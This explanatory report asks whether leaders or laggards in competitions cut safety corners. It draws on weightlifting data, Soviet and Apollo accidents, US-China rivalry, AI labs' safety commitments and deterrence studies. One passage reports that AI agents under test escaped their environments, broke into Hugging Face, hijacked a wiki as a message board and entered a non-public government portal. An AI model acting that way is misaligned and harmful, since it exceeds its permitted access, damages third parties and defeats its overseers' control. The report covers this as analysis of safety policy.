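### Weightlifters and unequal contests

Weightlifting provides a larger body of evidence, from professionals competing for real prizes. Athletes announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so researchers can measure how much risk they chose separately from whether they succeeded. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) analysed 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. It compared the same athlete at different ranks within the same competition, which removes most differences in ability.

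Risk-taking rose from first place to sixth and then fell. From about eighteenth place down, athletes took no more risk than the leader. Athletes in sixth place attempted about 1.8 kilograms more than those in first, according to estimates that allow for the effect of earlier lifts on rank. Simpler estimates put the difference at 0.65 to 0.89 kilograms. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by roughly 1.2 percentage points, so even an extra 1.8 kilograms lowers it by only about 2 percentage points.

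The details fit the idea that people gamble when doing so could change their prize. The largest jumps in risk came between first and second place and between third and fourth, where the medals stop. Athletes also attempted 1.2 kilograms more when the rival ahead was close and the one behind was far away, and 1.2 kilograms less when the reverse was true. The laggard in the model by Stafford and colleagues behaves in roughly this way, gambling when it has a fair chance and giving up when it doesn't.

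Weightlifters in the lead chose safer weights, but an athlete in sixth place was at least 10 per cent more likely to lift a given weight than the same athlete in first. Genakos and Pagliero attribute this to pressure. The link between rank and risk-taking may not extend to other contests. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examined professional teams and did not find the extra risk-taking that theory predicts from trailing teams.

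Weightlifters who fall far behind stop taking extra risks, but they still have to lift. To see whether people stop trying, March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, had 192 people at a Munich laboratory buy tickets in two-person lotteries. In equal contests, each point spent bought one ticket. In unequal ones, the stronger player got two tickets per point and the weaker player one. If the stronger player's advantage is $\eta$ and the prize is $R$, players who care only about their expected winnings should each spend

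$$x = \frac{\eta}{(\eta+1)^2}R.$$

When the players are equal, $\eta = 1$ and each should spend a quarter of the prize. When $\eta = 2$, both should spend two-ninths, or 11 per cent less. The weaker player gets less for each point, and the stronger can win just as often while spending less. In the later rounds of each part, after players had had some practice, they spent the following:

| Player | Prize 200: predicted | Prize 200: actual | Prize 1,000: predicted | Prize 1,000: actual |
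|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 60 | 250 | 260 |
| Weaker | 44 | 54 | 222 | 191 |
| Stronger | 44 | 59 | 222 | 259 |

With the larger prize, the weaker players spent 26.5 per cent less than players in equal contests, but the stronger players hardly cut their spending. This supports the claim that laggards give up, but counts against the claim that a lead lets the leader relax. March and Sahm suggest that favourites feel they deserve to win, which makes them more afraid of losing. They also cite an experiment by Rockenbach and Waligora in which both sides eased off once one had a fourfold advantage, so leaders may relax when the gap is wide enough.

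The discouragement may not last. The weaker players' average spending rose from 155 points in the first three rounds with the larger prize to 230 in the last three. They may have learned to compete, but different people held the weaker role in the early and late rounds. March and Sahm first assigned that role to the more risk-averse half of each session, and those people spent less in general.

Averages can also hide differences among weaker players, whose spending varied much more than that of equally matched players. In another contest experiment, *Inequality and Competitive Effort* (2021), disadvantaged players either gave up or matched their opponents. Drugov and Ryvkin show mathematically that inequality between contestants can raise or lower total effort, so it does not always discourage effort. These lotteries can show which players stop competing, but none included a safety choice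 that would show whether players compete recklessly.

### Soviet shortcuts

The Soviet Union spent much of the Cold War catching up with the United States in nuclear weapons and some of it defending a lead in space. It also had several terrible accidents. An accident counts as evidence about falling behind only if someone knowingly accepted a danger to save time and that decision contributed to the harm.

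The early history of Mayak, the first Soviet plutonium plant, is close to an example of a state taking more risks because it was behind. The United States had used atomic bombs in 1945, and Stalin wanted one as soon as possible. In January 1949, about seven months after the plant's first reactor started up, corrosion forced its operators to shut it down. The country had little uranium to spare, so workers pulled tens of thousands of radioactive fuel slugs out of the reactor to reuse them, and many received dangerous doses. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, sorted slugs himself. The plant also poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

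The plant's best-known accident is harder to blame on the race. In September 1957 a tank of waste exploded after its cooling system failed, and contaminated a large area of the Urals. Engineers had built the plant in a hurry, but they had had eight years since the first Soviet bomb test to make it safer. The United States was ahead, but its record was poor too. In 1945, engineers at Hanford, the American plutonium plant, let fuel cool for less time before processing it to get plutonium sooner, which released more radioactive iodine. The historian Kate Brown estimates in *Plutopia* that Hanford and Mayak each released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity over four decades, which would mean that being ahead did not make the Americans much cleaner.

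The explosion of an R-16 missile on its launch pad on 24 October 1960 provides the clearest documentary evidence of haste. Despite Khrushchev's boasts, the Soviet Union was well behind in usable long-range missiles, and the R-16 was supposed to be quicker to launch than its predecessor. The day before the explosion, technicians found leaks and electrical faults. Draining the corrosive fuel would have caused a long delay, so the managers ordered repairs with the tanks full. During launch preparations, the second-stage engine ignited and set off the fuel below. The fire killed at least 74 people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the missile forces, who was sitting near the rocket.

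A government commission under Leonid Brezhnev found a flaw in the control system. It also found that the managers had been too confident in the missile's safety and had made hasty decisions without working out the consequences. Why they hurried is less certain. The race gave them a reason, but so did the approaching anniversary of the Russian Revolution, when Soviet officials liked to announce successes.

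In space, the Soviet Union took similar risks while it was ahead. It had launched the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but by 1964 the Americans were preparing Gemini, a two-person spacecraft. That October, the Soviet Union flew three men on Voskhod 1, in a capsule adapted from a one-person design. To make room, the designers removed the ejection seat, and the crew flew without spacesuits. They could not have escaped if the rocket had failed early in the launch. The crew landed safely, and the Soviet Union claimed the first spaceflight with more than one person aboard.

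The missing equipment is well documented. Evidence for the motive comes largely from memoirs, which differ on whether Khrushchev demanded the flight or the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, proposed it. Either way, the case suggests that a state whose lead is shrinking may take the kind of risk people expect from one that is behind.

By April 1967 the Soviet Union had lost its lead in human spaceflight. American crews had flown ten Gemini missions, and no cosmonaut had flown for two years. The new Soviet spacecraft, Soyuz, had made two uncrewed flights and one failed launch attempt, all with serious faults. Soviet managers put Vladimir Komarov aboard Soyuz 1 anyway. A solar panel failed to open, and on his return the main parachute stayed in its container and he died on impact.

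The decision to fly a crew after those tests is good evidence of haste. Haste may explain the parachute failure, but that is an inference. The earlier flights had not exposed the defect, although another uncrewed flight might have. Historians have questioned the popular story that engineers had listed 203 faults and that Yuri Gagarin tried to stop the flight. The story rests mainly on what a former KGB officer said decades later.

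### Apollo as a test of the pattern

Three months before Komarov's death, a fire killed three American astronauts during a ground test of Apollo 1. The cabin held high-pressure pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not get out in time. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. The review board criticised the wiring, the workmanship and the inattention to crew safety. Flight director Gene Kranz later recalled telling his staff that they had been too eager to keep to the schedule and had ignored problems they saw every day.

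The United States was by then ahead in crewed spaceflight, so Apollo 1 counts against the idea that only laggards cut corners. But the Americans may not have felt ahead. In 1961, when they were behind, President Kennedy had set the deadline for a Moon landing, and Soviet secrecy made it hard to know how much the gap had changed since. If feeling behind is enough to make a country cut corners, a real lead offers little protection unless the leader knows it has one.

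Both countries then stopped flying crews, the United States for about 21 months and the Soviet Union for about 18. The United States was ahead but hardly more patient than the Soviet Union. In December 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first Saturn V rocket to carry people, although the previous Saturn V flight had suffered engine failures. Delays to the lunar lander and intelligence reports that a Soviet crew might get there first were both important reasons for the change of plan.

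These cases show that competition can make managers accept dangers they would otherwise avoid, but not that laggards do so more often than leaders. The cases are famous because they ended in accidents, and a fair comparison would also include the cautious decisions that nobody remembers. Soviet managers also worked under a political system that punished delay and hid failures, which may explain some of the risk-taking that looks like an effect of falling behind.

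### Did American strength dissuade China?

Dissuasion became official American policy in autumn 2001, when the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* listed it as one of four goals. The others were reassuring allies, deterring threats and defeating enemies if deterrence failed. In *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002), the Bush administration promised forces "strong enough to dissuade potential adversaries from pursuing a military build-up" that might equal or surpass American power.

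American planners did not expect rivals to stop competing altogether. In their 2001 strategy, they expected enemies to turn to cyberwar, terrorism and chemical or biological weapons rather than challenge the United States where it was dominant, as in air and naval power, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The QDR Goes to War*. The Pentagon's 2005 *National Defense Strategy of the United States of America* warned, in its section on dissuasion, that opponents would try to offset American advantages. Dissuasion could therefore mean that rivals don't build up at all, or only that they spend their money on something else.

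China chose to compete at sea and expanded its nuclear arsenal, which is not what either version predicted. It commissioned its first aircraft carrier in 2012, its second in 2019 and its third in 2025. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China counted more than 370 ships and submarines in the Chinese navy, the largest in the world by number. American ships are larger on average, and the United States has far more carriers. The Pentagon also estimated that China's nuclear arsenal had grown from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024.

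American superiority may even have encouraged part of China's build-up, since a government that believes it may have to fight a stronger navy has a reason to arm. In 1996, during a crisis over Taiwan, the United States sent two carrier groups to the area, and China could do little about it. China later developed missiles designed to hit carriers from the mainland, which cost far less than a matching fleet. But the Chinese military budget was already growing quickly in the 1990s, so the doctrine of 2001 can't have started the build-up.

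American strength may still have kept China from building more, or building it sooner, but nobody can observe what China would have done if the United States had been weaker. For example, China's nuclear arsenal was small before 2020. Chinese leaders may have thought that matching the United States' thousands of warheads was hopeless, or they may have believed that a couple of hundred were enough to deter an attack. Either belief would have led to the same arsenal. Records of Chinese officials considering a weapon and dropping it because of American strength would help to separate the two explanations, but outsiders have little access to them.

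The American economic lead was also shrinking. At market exchange rates, China's economy was about an eighth of the size of the American economy in 2001 and about three-quarters of its size in 2021. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China spent around 2 per cent of its GDP or less on its military for most of that time. China could build a large fleet without straining its economy the way the Soviet Union had. American forces remained stronger throughout, but Chinese planners could see that the gap in resources, which was supposed to make competition look hopeless, was closing.

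## What have AI developers and governments done when ahead or behind?

China has closed much of the gap with the United States economically, but not in its supply of AI chips. Its AI models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from its chip supply. At least one American company has made some of its safety promises depend on how far ahead it is.

### How far ahead is the United States?

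Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. Since 2023, every model with the top score has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out in December 2025, slightly more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored eight months earlier.

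An estimate of the gap between any two models is rough. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for DeepSeek-V3.2's score is 141.0 to 147.2. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range covers about five months of progress.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives the United States a much smaller lead. It found that the gap in performance had "effectively closed", that US and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). On Epoch's index, however, no Chinese model has ever been first. The two rankings use different tests, and a small percentage gap can also represent months of progress. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 5 per cent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out the same month, but with scores rising 14 points a year, that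 gap is about six months.

More recent figures from Epoch AI cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include most of the leading Chinese models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or eight points. At the usual rate of progress, gaining eight points would take about seven months, so the lead can be put at four or about seven months using the same scores.

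The gap in compute is much wider. Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. According to ChinaTalk, the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) compares only the top laboratories and puts the ratio at about 16 to 1, even counting chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Parrack's ratio between one leading American laboratory and one Chinese counterpart is only 3.5 to 1.

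| What is compared | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the same score | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Performance of the best models, March 2026 | 2.7% | Stanford, in Business Today |
| Compute, whole countries | 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| Compute, top laboratories together | 16 to 1 | IFP, in ChinaTalk |
| Compute, one laboratory against another | 3.5 to 1 | Parrack |

The compute ratios differ partly because some compare national totals, which show how much AI a country can run, while others compare laboratories' shares, which show how quickly a laboratory can develop its next model. The ratios of 16 and 3.5 may also differ because the estimates add together different numbers of laboratories.

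IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, so the lead depends on how many times the leader's compute has doubled relative to the laggard's. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes each worth a little over three months. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 9 to 1 should give a lead of about ten months, and 3.5 to 1 about six, which is close to the lag that Epoch observes. If the true ratio is 3.5 to 1, the difference in compute is therefore enough to account for the lag, whereas IFP's ratio would leave about half of the expected lead missing, which copying might explain.

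### How followers close the gap

IFP attributes the missing half to distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another. It estimates the effect at about 6.5 months, based on limited evidence that includes DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of fast following together are worth somewhat more, partly because a follower can wait for prices to fall. American laboratories pay a premium for new training data and practice tasks for their models, and suppliers often sell the same material for far less a few months later.

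The reported scale of distillation has grown quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese developers had extracted outputs from its Claude models in about 16 million exchanges, 13 million of which it attributed to MiniMax. ChinaTalk reports that a campaign by Alibaba had reached 151 million exchanges by September. Much of this activity targeted programming. A model that programs well can help build its successor, so copying that skill may help a follower in more ways than copying most other skills.

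American companies have tried to stop the distillation of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and look for suspicious patterns of use. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some of them sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does less to protect a model's programming ability, because customers can still see the code and the steps that produced it.

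Secrecy can make the American lead look smaller than it is. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add two months to the lead for this reason, making it nine months instead of seven, though this adjustment is one writer's estimate.

### Anthropic's promise to slow down while ahead

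Anthropic's own rules include the idea of using a lead to make time for safety work. Until February 2026, the company promised to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, though it could always revise the promise. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy explains that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

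Appendix A applies when Anthropic is ahead, meaning that it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Under this policy, a model is highly capable if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because AI is doing much of the research, with further acceleration likely to follow. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if more compute and better methods together normally improve AI ninefold in a year, they would have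 to improve it 81-fold.

The promise works much like the leader's choice in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers any lead over three months significant. If its rivals keep their pace, it can delay for three months before the promise lapses. Appendix A doesn't define a significant lead in months, so the actual delay could be longer or shorter.

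Leads of that length are uncommon between individual models. The top model has held its place for a median of about seven weeks, by Epoch AI's count. Companies can stay ahead longer than that because they can replace their own models. On Epoch's list of record-setters, OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and its successor o1 kept it until the end of March 2025. OpenAI therefore led for more than six months, and Google then led for 16 days.

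Even a company with a long lead might not be able to tell that it has one. Its rivals may have better models that they have not released, and "clear evidence" of what they will build soon is even harder to get. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies.

The condition would be easier to meet if AI began to speed up research at one company but not at the others. A gap of a few weeks could then become a large gap in performance, and the leader might have good reason to think it would not be overtaken. Anthropic wrote the clause for roughly this situation, which is not publicly known to have occurred yet.

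Appendix A also covers the case in which every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can argue strongly that its risks are contained. Anthropic then promises to match their standard, and to delay until it does, whether or not it is ahead. This promise does not apply if even one competitor is careless. Neither commitment therefore covers a close race against a careless rival, in which the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. Anthropic says that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover.

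In November 2026, the first part of the condition may have come true. Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for automated research (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged in a published safety document that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

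The other part of the condition, clear evidence that nobody else would soon catch up, looks much harder to satisfy. Later that month, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If that is right, Anthropic could seldom have such evidence.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite, argues that being honest about these constraints is better than making a promise Anthropic would not keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

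OpenAI had already made some of its safeguards depend on its rivals. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own protections at a stricter level. Outsiders could judge whether this clause applied because a release is public, whereas they cannot check what Anthropic believes about its lead. But a developer far behind OpenAI could trigger the clause by releasing a dangerous system, much as a reckless laggard makes the leader less careful in the game by Stafford and colleagues.

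### Why the leaders paused in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed failures of its own systems. Over the summer, AI agents it was testing escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Agents also took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board, and got into a non-public statistics portal for Australia's Medicare. Parrack, who lists these incidents, says OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. In September OpenAI paused training after another escape, and it scrapped the release of its latest model over safety concerns. Parrack estimates that such setbacks have delayed the company by weeks to months.

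OpenAI was one of the world's leading developers throughout this period, but that did not make it careful enough to prevent the incidents. It paused afterwards even though its competitors were close, so a developer doesn't need a long lead to pause. Embarrassment, legal risk or alarm among staff may be enough, though the public record doesn't show how much each contributed to OpenAI's decision.

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence that a leader will choose caution. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Its purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers a thief would need in order to copy it). He had already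 called for pacing after the summer's incidents, so they may have influenced the decision indirectly.

The delay was at least six weeks, almost as long as the median model stays in first place. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so the delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

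UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company continued smaller research projects, which would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and planned to move more than 100 other staff. It also said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

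Eleven days before the announcement, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. That money may have made a six-week delay easier to afford, and a reputation for safety may help the company with customers and regulators. The delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes slow down even when no accident forces it to, but this is one decision by a company whose founders had long promised to act this way.

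### Are trailing developers less careful?

Independent ratings give some support to the idea that developers who are behind take fewer precautions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers' safety practices. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five companies that were behind them in capability received grades in the D range: xAI and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China.

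Of the three leaders, Google received the lowest safety grade even though it had the highest score on Epoch AI's index in November 2025. Its Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, compared with 150.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 149.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The differences in score are small, but this pattern suggests that a company's priorities matter at least as much as a lead of a few months.

Resources do not explain all of the low grades either. Epoch estimates, with little confidence, that xAI used more than a hundred times as much compute to train Grok 4 as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. A company that can afford that much compute could afford more safety staff. xAI and Meta also operate under the same national laws as the three leaders, so their grades probably have more to do with their managers' choices than with resources or law.

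The possible causes are harder to separate for the Chinese companies, which have fewer chips and less money. Chinese law requires companies to pass a government security assessment before they offer many AI services to the public, but these assessments focus on political and other prohibited content. Companies also score higher on the index for publishing the kind of safety policies that became customary in the United States and Britain. A low grade for disclosure doesn't show whether a Chinese developer does very little testing or does more than it publishes.

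A developer that is behind may release models quickly because it fears falling further behind. It may also have less reason to wait, because its model is less dangerous than one the leader has already released, or because it earns its reputation by giving models away.

A better test would follow one company as its position changes. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model available, and promised safeguards regardless of what others did. In February 2026 it made some of those promises depend on what its competitors did, and a month later its best model ranked first in Stanford's comparison. Anthropic made the stricter promise when it was behind, though that promise may have been easier to make then because the most dangerous capabilities were further away. The November delay, which was an action rather than a promise, came when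 Anthropic was at or near the front.

Amodei argues that Anthropic can improve the industry by example. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. As the blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also admits that a company can set this kind of example from second place. If so, wanting to spread good practice is a weak reason to try to stay ahead.

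### Can the United States afford to slow down?

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the idea of pacing. In a second essay in November, Amodei argued that voluntary measures were not enough and that American law should require independent audits, as well as risk assessments before companies train new models. UA.News reports that on the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal for flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become.

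The American government has resisted slowing down. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Opponents of slowing down usually argue that China would continue at about the same speed and eventually take the lead. If American companies believed that, a promise to slow down only while ahead would not slow them for long.

Parrack replies that the lead in compute matters most. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and use more AI systems as researchers. Research speeds up less than proportionally, because researchers cannot split every problem into parts and work on them all at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory, with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. An American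 laboratory that gave up some of its lead could therefore match the Chinese pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies remain divided. At a ratio of 9 to 1, an American company would need a ninth of American compute to match a single Chinese project that used all of China's. The larger American companies might manage that, but their lead would be far smaller than 9 to 1. He also discusses the possibility that American restrictions on chip exports fail, which would shrink the ratio itself.

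Pacing may also set companies back less than it appears to. If careful work prevents accidents like OpenAI's, it also prevents the pauses that follow them. A slower pace would give companies time to protect their secrets, which a spy could otherwise steal, wiping out much of the lead overnight. However, Parrack's argument depends on companies using the time this way, and on incidents resulting more from haste than from the difficulty of controlling the systems at all.

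ChinaTalk compares two ways of slowing down: limits on compute or automated research, and longer delays before release. The limits would slow the growth of capabilities and reduce the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. By the arithmetic above, halving American laboratories' compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. Longer delays before release would shorten it less, because Chinese developers learn from new American models. But these delays would not slow progress inside the companies, so they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping during tests.

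A leader that slows down loses less of its lead if its rival's progress depends on the leader's new work. As a hypothetical example, suppose American laboratories work at half speed for a year. If Chinese laboratories keep their usual pace, the American lead shrinks by six months. But if half of Chinese progress comes from learning from new American work, Chinese laboratories slow to three-quarters of their usual speed, and the lead shrinks by only three months.

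The argument weakens if American companies succeed in stopping distillation. Chinese developers would then have less to lose from a delayed release and would be more likely to continue at their own speed. The lead should be longer, perhaps close to IFP's 13 months, but it would shrink faster if the leader slowed down.

Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks these calculations miss the main problem. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible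 and undesirable, and writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

Much of this dispute is about how long it would take to make advanced AI safe, which also determines how much a lead helps in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A lead of six to 12 months could cover much of the delay if safety required one more year of research. But if it required ten years, the United States would use up its lead before the research was finished, whether China was four or 14 months behind.

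Chinese critics such as *Global Times* see pacing as a way to preserve American dominance. Parrack's version gives them some reason for suspicion, since it works only if the United States keeps most of the world's AI chips, and he recommends using the time to protect the American lead. The United States might be able to accept a slowdown on those terms, but Beijing would have little reason to join.

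## Are stronger states attacked less often?

Researchers have used two centuries of wars and crises between states to test whether a lead stops rivals from attacking. Their results partly depend on whether they study all states, only states already in a crisis, or only states with nuclear weapons.

### Equal and unequal pairs

International relations theorists have long disagreed about whether equal or unequal power keeps the peace. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* explains that, under balance-of-power theory, rough equality is safest because no world government will stop a much stronger state from imposing its will on its neighbours. Power-preponderance theorists think inequality is safer. They argue that a weak state won't start a war it expects to lose, and a strong one can usually get what it wants without fighting, whereas two states of about equal strength may each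 believe they would win.

Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, examined the outbreak of war between all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. He measured power with an index that combines population, industrial output and military strength. A state had overwhelming preponderance if it scored at least ten times as high as the other. Considered alone, approximate equality in power was associated with war. When Bremer considered all six of his factors together, pairs without overwhelming preponderance were still more likely to go to war, but four factors mattered more. In descending order, these were sharing a border, having no alliance, lacking an advanced economy and lacking a democratic government. Only the presence of a major power mattered less.

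These results suggest that unequal pairs of states fight less, but they do not show that stronger states are attacked less. Bremer's analysis concerns whether two states went to war, not which of them attacked. An unequal pair may be peaceful because the weaker state gives in to every demand, which benefits only the leader. Major powers are also involved in more wars, so a state that grows stronger may face less danger from each rival but fight more often overall. The United States fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, though none of those countries had attacked its territory.

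The data also cover only wars between states in which at least 1,000 people died in battle. This excludes Israel's 1981 bombing of the Iraqi reactor and would exclude Hamas's October 2023 attack on Israel. The power index has problems too. By 2007 it ranked China well above the United States, largely because China had more people and made more steel.

A later study by Huth, Gelpi and Bennett looked only at great powers already in confrontations, analysing 97 cases from 1816 to 1984 to see which ones escalated. It compared deterrence theory with structural realism, which explains war by how power is distributed among all the great powers. The evidence gave considerable support to the predictions of deterrence theory, but not to any of those from structural realism. The costs and benefits facing the two states in a dispute may therefore be a better guide to escalation than the wider distribution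 of power.

### Strength at the point of attack

A state can be stronger than its rival overall but weaker where the rival might attack. This matters most in extended deterrence, in which one state tries to protect another. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, Huth and Russett (1984) examined 54 cases from 1900 to 1980. They found that deterrence succeeded more often when the local military balance favoured the defender, and when the defender had close economic and political ties to the country it was protecting. Success was not systematically related to the overall strategic balance, or to whether the defender had a military alliance with that country.

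Britain and France promised to defend Poland in 1939, but this did not deter Germany from invading. The two allies had large empires and powerful navies but no troops in Poland, so they could do little to stop Germany from conquering it within weeks. Hitler also doubted that they would fight, and he was planning a short war, in which their greater resources would help them less than in a long one.

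In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), Huth reached a similar conclusion from 58 cases. Deterrence was stronger when the defender could deny the attacker a quick, decisive victory. It also worked better when the defender matched the other side's moves, answering threats firmly and concessions with concessions. It was more likely to fail if the defender had previously backed down under pressure or refused to compromise at all.

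*A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) models how attackers and defenders respond to each other and uses the same model for its statistical analysis. It finds that the balance of forces, nuclear weapons, alliances, arms transfers, trade and the type of government all influenced the two sides' decisions. Many of these findings contradict earlier research, which may have found no relationship between alliances and successful deterrence because of its older statistical methods.

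### When has deterrence succeeded?

Huth and Russett counted deterrence as successful in 34 of their 58 cases (59 per cent). Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed much of the same history but accepted only ten cases as real tests of deterrence, with at most two successes. Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) examines why the two pairs reached such different results despite agreeing on the definition of successful deterrence.

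Huth and Russett, like Lebow and Stein, define deterrence as successful when a state considers attacking but decides not to because of what the defender might do. It is hard to know whether a state seriously considered an attack. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted stronger evidence of intentions, including documents, because a government can move troops for many reasons. They thought Iraq was probably bluffing when it threatened Kuwait in 1961, and they found no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning to attack Turkey in 1947. If those states never intended to attack, these cases were not deterrence successes.

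Huth and Russett replied that Lebow and Stein had no consistent rules for judging intentions independently of the outcome. This is a serious problem because historians know which crises ended in war. They may look harder for signs of a planned attack when one took place, and more readily dismiss a threat as a bluff when no attack followed.

Compromises are also hard to classify. Suppose a state threatens to invade its neighbour, and a third country promises to defend the neighbour but also persuades it to give up a province. The invasion doesn't happen. Deterrence succeeded if the attacker would otherwise have taken the whole country, but failed if the aim was to prevent any loss. Huth and Russett counted substantial concessions under threat of force as failures, as when Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*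 instead treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure, using a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985.

Fearon points out that a threat can affect a state that isn't about to attack. If its victim will probably give in, a state has no need to plan an invasion, but a defender's threat may still stop it from extracting concessions. Lebow and Stein's stricter standard can miss successes of this kind.

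### Attacks that never happen

When a defender's strength deters a rival from making a threat, there is no crisis for researchers to study. Crisis data include only the rivals that made threats anyway, and these are unusually willing to fight. This selection effect can make strength appear useless or even harmful.

Suppose a country has 100 potential attackers. Eighty are opportunists who want an easy gain, and 20 are determined enough to risk a war. The table compares what might happen if the country looked weak or strong.

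| | Country looks weak | Country looks strong |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists that threaten it | 80 | 0 |
| Determined rivals that threaten it | 20 | 10 |
| Rivals that back down after it responds | 80 | 2 |
| Rivals that attack | 20 | 8 |
| Success rate in observed crises | 80% | 20% |

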